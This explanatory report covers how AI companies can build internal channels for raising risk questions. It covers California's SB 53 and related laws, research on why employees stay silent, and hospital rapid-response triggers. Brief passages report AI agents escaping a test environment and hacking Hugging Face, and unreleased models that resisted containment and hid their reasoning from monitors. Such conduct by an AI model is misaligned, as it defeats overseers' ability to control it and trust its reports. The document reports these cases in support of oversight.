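# Designing internal channels for raising AI risk questions

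## What an escalation channel does and what the law now requires

An escalation channel is an agreed route by which a question or concern inside an organisation reaches someone with the knowledge and authority to settle it. Hospitals use these channels to get help for a patient who is getting worse, and aviation uses them to collect reports of near misses. At a company that builds or uses AI, someone might use one to report a system that looks unsafe but that they have no power over. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to keep an internal channel for the most serious of these reports, but the law does not cover most of what staff need to ask.

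Suppose an engineer works at a company that trains AI models and also runs them for its own staff. Reading the logs of an internal coding assistant, the engineer sees no blocked requests for eleven days. The assistant is supposed to sit behind a safety filter, a separate program that refuses requests for help with things like growing a pathogen. A working filter blocks something most days, if only by mistake. Someone may have switched the filter off, the filter may be working but the logging broken, or the safety team may have approved an exemption and told nobody. The engineer can't tell which and doesn't know whom to ask, because one team runs the assistant, another built the filter, and the security desk handles break-ins. This example is invented, but Anthropic has had a real case of missing filters.

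### The six stages

An AI risk question goes through six stages before it is settled: noticing, raising, triage and routing, decision, answer, and record. It can be dropped at any stage.

Noticing means seeing something and recognizing that it may matter. Several people may have opened the same log that week, but only one thought the blank column meant something. That person (the raiser) then has to take the matter to the intake, where someone has the job of receiving and recording it. A message in a busy chat thread doesn't count unless reading that thread is part of someone's work.

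Whoever receives the case judges how serious and urgent it is (triage) and sends it to the person who should handle it (routing). This case is urgent until someone rules out the worst explanation, and it should go to whoever can read the filter's settings. Checking them might take ten minutes.

If the filter turns out to be off, the decision owner must choose between switching it back on, taking the assistant offline, and leaving it off for a few days while a fix goes in. The decision owner is a named person who must settle the case and can order action. The engineer who reads the settings may well lack the authority to shut down a tool that hundreds of colleagues use.

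The person who raised the question then needs an answer, and needs it just as much when the finding is routine, such as a logging fault that left the filter working. Finally, the company keeps a record of what the engineer asked, who decided, when and why. The next person who finds a blank log can consult the record, and if three internal systems lose their filters in one quarter, someone has a chance of noticing the pattern.

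### Questions, concerns, incidents and alleged breaches

On Tuesday morning, the engineer has a question about whether the filter should be off here. Someone raising a question doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Someone raising a concern thinks something could do harm, although nothing has happened and nobody has broken a rule. For example, the engineer might know that the filter is off by design and still think this is unwise on a system open to so many people. An incident is an event, such as an unfiltered assistant giving someone instructions it should have refused to give. An alleged breach is an accusation that a person or the company broke the law or the company's own policy, for instance that a manager disabled the filter to meet a deadline and told the team to keep quiet.

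A case can move through all four categories in a day, so its label at intake is a first guess. The label still matters because each category needs different handling. A question needs someone who knows the answer, and a concern needs someone who will weigh it. An incident needs someone to stop the harm before anyone debates the causes. An alleged breach needs an investigator who does not report to the accused.

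Many companies already have a route for reporting an alleged breach, often a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and that an outside firm may run. OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies for raising concerns. The misconduct route would work badly for the engineer's question. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, lists what a whistleblowing policy should contain, including a definition of the wrongdoing it covers, investigation procedures with timelines, a way to appeal, and measures to protect the person reporting. These provisions make sense when one person accuses another, but the engineer isn't claiming that anybody did wrong. An investigator would also have to keep the matter away from anyone it might implicate, which here means the people who built the filter and could answer the question quickly.

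Legal caution also makes using an internal channel a more serious step. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR, suggests consulting a lawyer before using internal reporting channels or going to the authorities, since this can help to secure legal protection. That is good advice for someone about to accuse an employer, but nobody will hire a lawyer to ask a routine question, such as whether a filter is on.

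The reverse error is rarer but probably worse each time it happens, because an allegation sent to the ordinary question queue can reach the accused manager. A company therefore needs both routes and a way to move a case from one to the other when its nature changes.

### Team talk, escalation and outside reports

Most doubts don't need an escalation channel. An engineer asks a colleague, who remembers an exemption and finds the email about it. In ordinary discussions like this, the team has the knowledge and authority to settle the question, and nobody keeps a record. Internal escalation begins when the team lacks either one. The question then becomes a case, and someone owes an answer to the person who raised it.

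Reporting to an outside authority differs from reporting internally because the organisation no longer controls what follows. People tend to confuse the duty a company may have to report an incident to the state with the right an employee may have to take information to a regulator without the company's consent. In California, employees have this right even if they haven't tried the internal route first. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the state's AI law, describes this as one of the law's strengths.

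### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

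Only large frontier developers must run an internal channel. The duty is in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the act. The company must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can make a disclosure anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information shows either that the company has broken the act's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk is putting the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger. Every month the company must update the person who made the disclosure on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a disclosure accuses.

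That last duty requires the company to share the disclosures and responses themselves, rather than a quarterly summary. A director who reads a raiser's own words may notice things that a summary would leave out. The section leaves much else unspecified. It sets no time limit for settling a case and doesn't require a named decision owner, so a company could send "still investigating" every month for a year without obviously breaking the law.

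A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI point out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. They also worry that a threshold this high and this hard to calculate will discourage people from reporting.

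The law does not make clear who may use the process. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." That could mean only a few members of a safety team, or anyone who works on information security. The broader reading is possible because the Labor Code part of SB 53 treats unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident even when the only result is loss of property. LawAI expect that a court may have to choose between the two readings. Neither covers contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

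The engineer with the blank log may not be covered, but might still be protected by California's general whistleblower statute, which applies to any employee who has reasonable cause to report a violation. Large developers must describe in a published safety framework how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and failing to follow the framework is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company promised in its framework to have a filter on internal systems, a missing filter may break the law. The engineer would have to know what the company promised, which is a lot to expect of someone looking at a log.

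The act's protection against retaliation also has a gap. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous process, but a covered employee who suffers retaliation for using it can sue under section 1107.1 only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger or violation. So a person could use the channel as the law intends, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that section. The state's fine for breaching whistleblower protections is at most $10,000, which LawAI thinks will not deter a company of this size. A lawsuit for damages might deter it. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

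Separately, every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For reporting, the definition of an incident is narrower, and theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

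In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company that escalated only what it must report would therefore have had no reason to escalate one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked California to toughen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks.

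### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and does not require an internal channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act has no whistleblower provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, copies California's anonymous process almost word for word, including its monthly updates and quarterly sharing. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter.

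| Rules | In force | Anonymous internal process | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Required of large developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) | Required of large developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
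| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Not prescribed | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

When each reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin, at the latest, when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Neither act specifies whether a company has "learned" what one of its engineers typed into a question queue on a Friday evening. A careful company would assume that it has, which leaves until Monday evening to get the message to someone who can recognise a reportable incident.

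Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits cover the published framework and related duties, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls. The anonymous process is in a different section of the act, so an auditor need not check whether anyone has used it or received a monthly update.

The *Code of Practice*'s examples of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that staff "actively" use, with appropriate action taken on reports, and anonymous surveys showing that staff know about the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns. Kodama and Chen list maintaining such channels as a requirement for signatories, but the Code offers these examples only as indicators. Even so, it comes closer than any of the three state laws to addressing whether a channel works.

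### The example company

Suppose the engineer's company has 1,000 staff and its channel receives 200 cases a year, including simple questions. Over 50 working weeks, that is four cases a week. Five of the 200 are serious, meaning that a wrong or late answer could let real harm through. A serious case arrives every ten weeks on average, and it may look much like the others. A single specialist examines every case and can finish five a week, so incoming cases take up 80 per cent of the specialist's capacity, a share known as utilisation. These figures are invented for illustration.

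If this company were a large frontier developer, SB 53's rules for the anonymous process would apply to very few of the 200 cases. Nearly all of the 195 lesser ones would be questions and modest concerns, far below a danger to 50 lives. Even one of the five serious cases, such as a filter missing from an internal tool, might not qualify. The company would have to decide for itself how to handle the rest. The 200 cases also exclude people who saw the blank log and closed it, and the company has no count of them.

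## Why people who see an AI risk stay silent

Some of the people who closed the blank log may not have known where to take a question about it. Others may have doubted that an empty column was worth raising, expected nothing to come of asking, or worried about the consequences for themselves. Each reason needs its own remedy. An anonymous reporting line won't help someone who has never heard of it, and publicizing the line won't help someone who thinks nobody reads the reports.

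Most of the research deals with people's fear of speaking up and their belief that it would be futile, and most of it comes from ordinary workplaces. There is little evidence from inside AI companies, and much of it comes from people who eventually talked to a journalist.

### How common silence is

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Nearly a third worked in financial services, and the rest in fields such as consulting, pharmaceuticals and advertising. The interviewers asked whether employees felt able to raise problems with those above them, what they had held back, and what they thought would have happened if they had spoken up.

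Of the 40 people, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise something they considered important, yet about half of the group said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Since only six had never held back, at least 14 of those who called themselves comfortable had also kept quiet about something. A company that judges its channel by a staff survey, one of the indicators in the EU's Code of Practice, could therefore find that people are generally comfortable speaking up and miss that they have withheld an important concern.

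The 85 per cent figure counts everyone who had ever stayed silent about a concern, including someone who raised nineteen concerns and withheld the twentieth. A company needs to know its capture rate, the share of matters people should have raised that they did raise, and these interviews don't measure it. The group was also small, inexperienced and fairly young. Milliken and colleagues suspected that their figure was, if anything, too low, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

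The interviews also started with issues that people already thought important and bosses they already knew how to find. They are good evidence about people who stay silent because they are afraid or think speaking up is futile, but they could hardly have identified people who didn't know where to go or who had looked at a problem and decided it was nothing.

### Not knowing the route

A company may have a perfectly good channel and still lose the engineer's case, because the engineer doesn't know the channel exists.

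AIWI interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies when OpenAI was the only large one that had published its whistleblowing policy. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and was uncomfortable asking about them. AIWI is a campaigning organisation and chose these remarks as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. But the discomfort is understandable, because asking a manager or the legal department how to report a concern suggests that you have one. Staff therefore need to be able to find the procedures without asking anyone.

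Regulators have had the same trouble on a larger scale. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, note that the whistleblower programmes of two US financial regulators started slowly, possibly because too few people had heard of them. They recommend mandatory training and public endorsements for any future AI office. A company can publicise its own channel with less effort. A link on the page where the engineer reads the log would probably do more than an annual training course, because the engineer would see it when a doubt arose.

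Some workplaces have no channel for raising questions about risk. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists the absence of formal and informal channels among the management practices that researchers most often connect with silence. An AI company with only a misconduct hotline is close to having no channel, because most questions about AI risk don't accuse anyone of misconduct.

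### Doubting that the matter counts

People also keep quiet because they don't think they have enough information to raise a concern. The best evidence comes from research on implicit voice theories (Detert and Edmondson, *Implicit Voice Theories*, 2011), which are beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. People take these beliefs for granted and rarely test them.

Detert and Edmondson ran four studies. In the first, they interviewed people at a single large corporation. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson describes it as a multinational high-tech company and puts the number of interviewees at more than 230, from every level, region and function. In the second study, they used a survey to check whether the beliefs they found there were common elsewhere. In the last two, they built a questionnaire for five of the beliefs and found that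 the answers helped predict who stayed silent, even after allowing for personality, attitudes and working conditions.

One of the five is that nobody should raise an issue without proof or a clear solution. This is a bad rule for AI risk. The engineer has neither, and can't get proof without access to the filter's settings, which belong to another team. If the engineer waits for certainty, the person who could settle the matter in ten minutes won't hear about it, and the unfiltered assistant could tell someone something dangerous in the meantime.

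The interviewees at the high-tech company held back suggestions for improvement as well as bad news. The risk of punishment alone seems unlikely to explain why they withheld suggestions, because few managers punish a helpful idea. Detert and Edmondson argue that people apply rules they learned long before, from parents, teachers and coaches, to situations the rules don't fit. Knoll, Neves and colleagues add in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that people may be able to describe these beliefs if asked, but not notice that the beliefs influence their behavior.

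Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations and found that people in the same team or organisation tended to share unspoken rules. These rules helped explain why people stayed silent, even after the researchers accounted for how open the team's manager was and how welcoming the organisation seemed. The data could not show how the rules develop. If a team already believes that people shouldn't bring half-formed worries to strangers, announcing a new channel may change very little.

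Inexperience adds to the same doubt. Thirteen of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned their own lack of experience, tenure or rank, more than mentioned any single fear. A new engineer who sees an empty column has to consider that everyone else may know why it is empty. Edmondson describes research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues in US manufacturing and service companies, in which feeling safe taking risks with one another helped people speak up despite a lack of confidence. Hospitals have studied this hesitation closely in nurses deciding whether to call for help, and their main answer has been to write down in advance what should prompt a call.

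LawAI worries that California's threshold of more than 50 lives may add to employees' doubts. A company can correct this by telling staff that a question needs no proof and that being wrong is fine. It then has to honor that when someone raises a false alarm, since most questions will not reveal a real problem.

### Expecting no result

Ten of Milliken and colleagues' 40 interviewees said that speaking up would make no difference. Several asked what the point would be.

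*I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, draws on a distinction between "acquiescent" silence, in which people would like to speak but expect no change, and "defensive" silence, in which they weigh the risks and decide to protect themselves. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* argues that speaking up depends mostly on whether people expect it to have an effect, while holding back depends mostly on whether they feel safe, and that the two are only weakly correlated. If that is right, a company could remove every risk of punishment and still hear few concerns.

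Lack of power seems to be one reason people stay silent. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. They ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. Software engineers had a version of the problem before the present generation of AI models. In 2023 David Widder and colleagues published *It's about power*, a study of what ethical concerns software engineers had and what they felt they could do about them.

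People pick up this expectation partly by watching others. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had held something back, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the same problem and were equally reluctant to raise it. One kept quiet after learning that a colleague had gone to the boss and been told to expect nothing more. A single ignored question can therefore discourage other people from asking their own, and the company's records won't show the questions they never asked.

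AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects cases from public sources. In one, Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking clarification inside Google about a censored search engine for China before resigning. The collection also includes reports that xAI's safety team warned internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material and that the company did not act. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate these accounts.

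AI staff's current worries are even harder for an ordinary channel to settle. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Others feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and employees at several companies thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. More than two years earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on similar fears.

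Mills reported what people feared. Her article doesn't measure how many had used an internal channel or what came of it, but it helps explain why someone might not use one. The owner of a missing filter can switch it back on, but only the executives can decide to stop training a model, and an employee who thinks they are out of touch has little reason to write to them. The company can't promise that such an employee will get their way, but it can promise that a named person will consider the argument and reply with reasons.

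### Fearing the cost

The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned fears involving coworkers more often than fear of dismissal. Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Nine mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Eight did not want to upset or embarrass someone else or get them into trouble. These groups overlap because most people gave more than one reason.

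Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labeled a "troublemaker" could harm an employee. Coworkers trust the person less and leave them out of discussions. Without information and cooperation, the person does worse work, which then seems to confirm the label. The researchers call this speculative, and their evidence is what people feared would happen, since the study did not follow anyone's career. Still, it is a plausible account of how someone could suffer serious harm for speaking up without any manager deciding to punish them.

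The engineer's question carries some of this risk. Asking why the filter is off suggests that whoever runs the assistant made a mistake, and the engineer may need that person's help next week. Another unspoken rule that Detert and Edmondson identified is that managers feel they own current practices and take a challenge to them as a threat. Making these questions routine would help, because a question about settings doesn't come across as an accusation when people ask about them every day.

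Some features of AI companies probably make speaking up riskier. Beri and Baker argue that AI workers may be giving up unusually lucrative careers, and that the field is small enough for word to spread. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise the company, which AIWI says put about $2 million of equity at risk, 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, then brought two legal cases and won both. He received about £10,000 and was still out of work when AIWI published his story.

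Leak investigations can also frighten employees who have no plans to leak anything. AIWI includes a February 2026 account of OpenAI's security team using a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and email, to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. A company has legitimate reasons to investigate leaks, but an employee who hears about the tool may reasonably wonder whether it could also identify the author of an anonymous internal report.

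One insider told AIWI that they expected subtle, indirect consequences from using official channels and thought dismissal was less likely. Protection from retaliation works best against provable acts, such as dismissal or demotion, and is much weaker when a colleague stops replying to messages.

### Learning from people who did speak

Beri and Baker randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded what had pushed the person towards speaking and what had held them back.

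Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43 per cent of cases, a lack of trust that anyone would act in at least 40 per cent, and social pressure in at least 47 per cent. The true figures could be far higher, because the sources often left the point unclear. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation was a deterrent for 13 people and not for five, but could not tell for the other 12, so the range is 43 to 83 per cent. The fear was well founded, since between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers did suffer retaliation.

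The sample can't show whether fear keeps people quiet, because everyone in it spoke. Suppose 100 people saw serious wrongdoing and 30 of them reported it, 13 of whom were afraid. If 30 of the 70 silent people were also afraid, then fear made no difference, because about 30 per cent of both the frightened and the unafraid reported it. If 63 of the silent people were afraid, only 17 per cent of the frightened reported it, against 71 per cent of the others. Data from the 30 who reported would be the same in both cases, so researchers also have to ask the 70 who didn't.

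Some causes of silence can't appear in a sample of whistleblowers, because everyone in it found a way to report and thought the matter serious enough to do so. Beri and Baker tried to offset this weakness by collecting information on colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet, but they found too little to release as data.

The figure for anonymity has a similar flaw, because the sample came from lists of famous cases and people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Only four of the 30, or 13 per cent, sought to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two later had their identities exposed. By contrast, AIWI's collection has 16 anonymous cases and six named ones. AIWI picked those 22 from more than 70 it reviewed, and drew the anonymous ones from reports to journalists over a single year. Neither collection can be used to estimate how many employees would want anonymity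 from an internal channel.

The two sources also differ on how often people report internally first. All six of AIWI's named whistleblowers did, compared with half of Beri and Baker's 30. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that almost all of the many whistleblowers its writer has worked with had tried an official channel and failed before approaching the media. But journalists mostly meet people whose internal reports went badly, since someone whose concern was resolved internally has little reason to contact the press.

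### Surveys of AI staff

A good survey would ask a known group of AI workers whether they had seen something worrying, then compare those who raised it with those who didn't. AIWI has worked with Coventry University to design a survey that partly meets this standard, and the university's ethics board has approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report on the findings.

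Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies. It controls where it recruits them, asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. These checks may keep out impostors, but they don't make the sample representative. People with a grievance may be more likely to take part, and the most frightened people less likely, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The survey will therefore be more useful for learning what the obstacles are than for estimating how many people face them.

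Two more dramatic figures are in circulation, but both are weak evidence. In one case, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety concern. The number comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. The survey item covered worries about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and it included the explanation that speaking up felt professionally risky. We therefore can't tell from the figure how many people stayed silent out of fear rather than for other reasons, or how many were worried about a dangerous model rather than an exaggerated sales claim.

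The other figure comes from a survey of 2,400 UK executives and employees by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, while 90 per cent of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns. The gap may well be real, but the respondents use AI in ordinary businesses, and people who train frontier models could be more or less afraid to report problems.

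### Matching the design to the reason

No study described here introduced an escalation channel and measured whether more people spoke up, so the design steps in the table are inferences from the causes of silence. A company that doesn't know which cause is the main one among its staff should probably start with the first two rows, which take few resources and carry little risk.

| Reason for silence | Main evidence | Design step that could address it |
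|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the route | AIWI's interviews with AI staff; a few remarks, with no count | One intake for every kind of case, with a link in the tools people already use, so that nobody has to ask where it is |
| Doubting that the matter counts | Detert and Edmondson; Knoll and colleagues; ordinary workplaces | Written triggers with examples, and a plain rule that a question needs no proof and no solution |
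| Expecting no result | Milliken and colleagues, 10 of 40 people; Beri and Baker, at least 40 per cent of people who spoke anyway | A named decision owner, a date for the answer, reasons with every answer, and examples of past cases that staff can read |
| Fearing the cost | Milliken and colleagues, 12 of 40 fearing a label and 9 fearing punishment; Beri and Baker, at least 43 per cent fearing retaliation | Routine handling of ordinary questions so that asking marks nobody out, plus a separate anonymous route and protection from retaliation for allegations |

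## When to raise something: triggers from hospital rapid-response teams

Even after being told that a question needs no proof, the engineer still wonders whether a blank log is worth asking about. Nurses face a similar doubt when a patient looks worse than an hour ago but isn't obviously in danger. Many hospitals have tried to remove that doubt by listing the signs that should prompt a call for help and letting any member of staff make the call. Researchers have studied these systems for more than 20 years and keep finding that people see a listed sign and still don't call.

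### How a rapid-response team works

Patients often get visibly worse for hours before their hearts stop. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, give a median of six hours, which should be long enough to help. Traditionally, a nurse told a junior doctor, who might have little training in resuscitation and might then ask someone more senior. A separate article, also called *Rapid response systems*, notes that formal consultations between specialists often take hours or even days. In 1989, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first medical emergency team to reach these patients sooner.

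*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) describes how a rapid-response team works at a Portuguese hospital. On most wards, staff check each patient's vital signs every six hours. If a reading meets one of the written criteria, they dial a direct number to the intensive care unit, and a doctor and a nurse experienced in resuscitation come to the bedside. The team examines the patient, starts treatment and may move the patient to intensive care. The caller doesn't need permission from the doctor in charge.

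This arrangement separates the right to summon help from the right to decide on treatment. A nurse without the authority to prescribe a drug can call in someone who can prescribe it. Similarly, the engineer with the blank log has no authority over the coding assistant, but could have the right to require a check of its filter without first asking the team that runs it.

### Signs, scores and worry

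The simplest criterion is a single sign past a fixed limit. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) describes MERIT, a large Australian trial that used such limits. Staff were told to call the emergency team if a patient took fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, had a pulse below 40 or above 140, or had a systolic blood pressure below 90. They were also told to call for a sudden drop in consciousness, repeated or long seizures, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. Any one of these was enough. Staff could carry the list on a card and apply it without arithmetic.

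A patient can be in trouble without crossing any of those limits, so many hospitals add up smaller abnormalities in an early-warning score. Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen (2017), in *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, describe the version used in hospitals around Copenhagen. Each vital sign is scored from 0 to 3. For example, an alert patient might be breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with a pulse of 115 (2), an oxygen saturation of 94 per cent (1), a temperature of 38.5°C (1) and a systolic pressure of 105 (1). None of these readings would have prompted a call in MERIT, but together they add up to 7. At 7, a doctor must see the patient within 30 minutes, nurses must repeat the measurements every hour, and staff should consider calling the team. At 9 or more, a senior doctor or the team has to assess the patient.

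Scores have weaknesses too. A patient whose breathing speeds up from 25 to 44 breaths a minute is clearly getting worse, but the score stays the same because 25 already earns the maximum for breathing rate. Staff also miscalculate scores. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviews one study in which staff miscalculated the score for 18.9 per cent of patients, with more errors at higher scores, and a simulation in which only 11 per cent of trained nurses calculated it correctly.

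The last kind of trigger is worry, which needs no measurement. MERIT's list ended with "serious worry" about any patient, and the Portuguese hospital has a similar entry for patients who meet none of the other criteria. When pressed, nurses in Petersen and colleagues' interviews could usually say what had caused a gut feeling. They had noticed skin colour, sweating, an odd pattern of breathing, or a patient who said they felt unwell, none of which adds to the score. Flabouris, Chen and colleagues (2010) found that worry prompted a larger share of emergency calls in hospitals with a medical emergency team than in those without one. A "worried" criterion also protects nurses who call on a hunch, because they are following the rules.

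### The MERIT trial

Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, while the other 11 continued as usual. They collected data for two months, spent four months training staff at the 12 hospitals, and then compared the two groups' cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care over six months.

In the MERIT study, published in the *Lancet*, hospitals that introduced a rapid-response team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of bad outcomes was similar, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.640).

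One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. Of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff called the team for only 30 per cent. The figure was 95 per cent for patients who had a cardiac arrest, but an arrest is itself one of the criteria and hard to ignore. For other unexpected deaths it was 8 per cent. MERIT is therefore better evidence of the effect of telling staff to call than of the effect of the calls themselves.

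Researchers have offered several other explanations:

- **Too few hospitals.** A commentary on Hillman and colleagues' trial in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* suggested that even 23 hospitals might not have been enough to detect a benefit. They also differed enormously. Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, show that the starting rate of bad outcomes ranged from 0.58 to 19.83 per 1,000 admissions among the 12 hospitals that got a team.
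- **Too little preparation.** *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* contrasts MERIT's four months of training with 12 months at a single hospital, where staff called the team for 48.7 of every 1,000 surgical patients.
- **The wrong signs.** *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, points out that fewer than half of the patients who needed intensive care urgently had met the criteria at all.
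- **Help by another route.** According to the same protocol, staff referred about 90 per cent of patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams in both groups of hospitals, so the formal list may have added little.

The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit, because most of the bad outcomes were unplanned admissions to intensive care, and a good early call can lead to one. Maharaj and colleagues found that about a third of patients went to intensive care straight after a team saw them.

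These explanations are hard to separate, and some may be excuses. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that all 12 hospitals nonetheless still had their teams in 2007, and that five of the 11 comparison hospitals had started one by 2005. The low calling rate is the most useful finding for a company writing its own triggers, because publishing a list is easy but doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

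### Do more calls lead to better outcomes?

Reviews since MERIT have mostly found fewer cardiac arrests in hospitals with a team, but have disagreed about deaths. *Rapid response teams* (Chan, Jain and Nallmothu, 2010) found no definitive evidence of lower hospital mortality. Maharaj and colleagues (2015) pooled 29 studies and found 13 per cent lower mortality among adults and 35 per cent fewer cardiac arrests. But 24 of those studies compared a hospital before and after it started a team, with no comparison hospital over the same period.

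That design can easily make a new team look more effective than it is, because hospitals change for many reasons. In MERIT, arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial in the two groups combined, although nearly half of the hospitals had no new team. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 randomised trial in which the share of patients who needed resuscitation fell from 4.86 to 3.61 per cent after a team began work. Once the researchers allowed for changes over time and differences between groups of patients, the estimated effect was zero.

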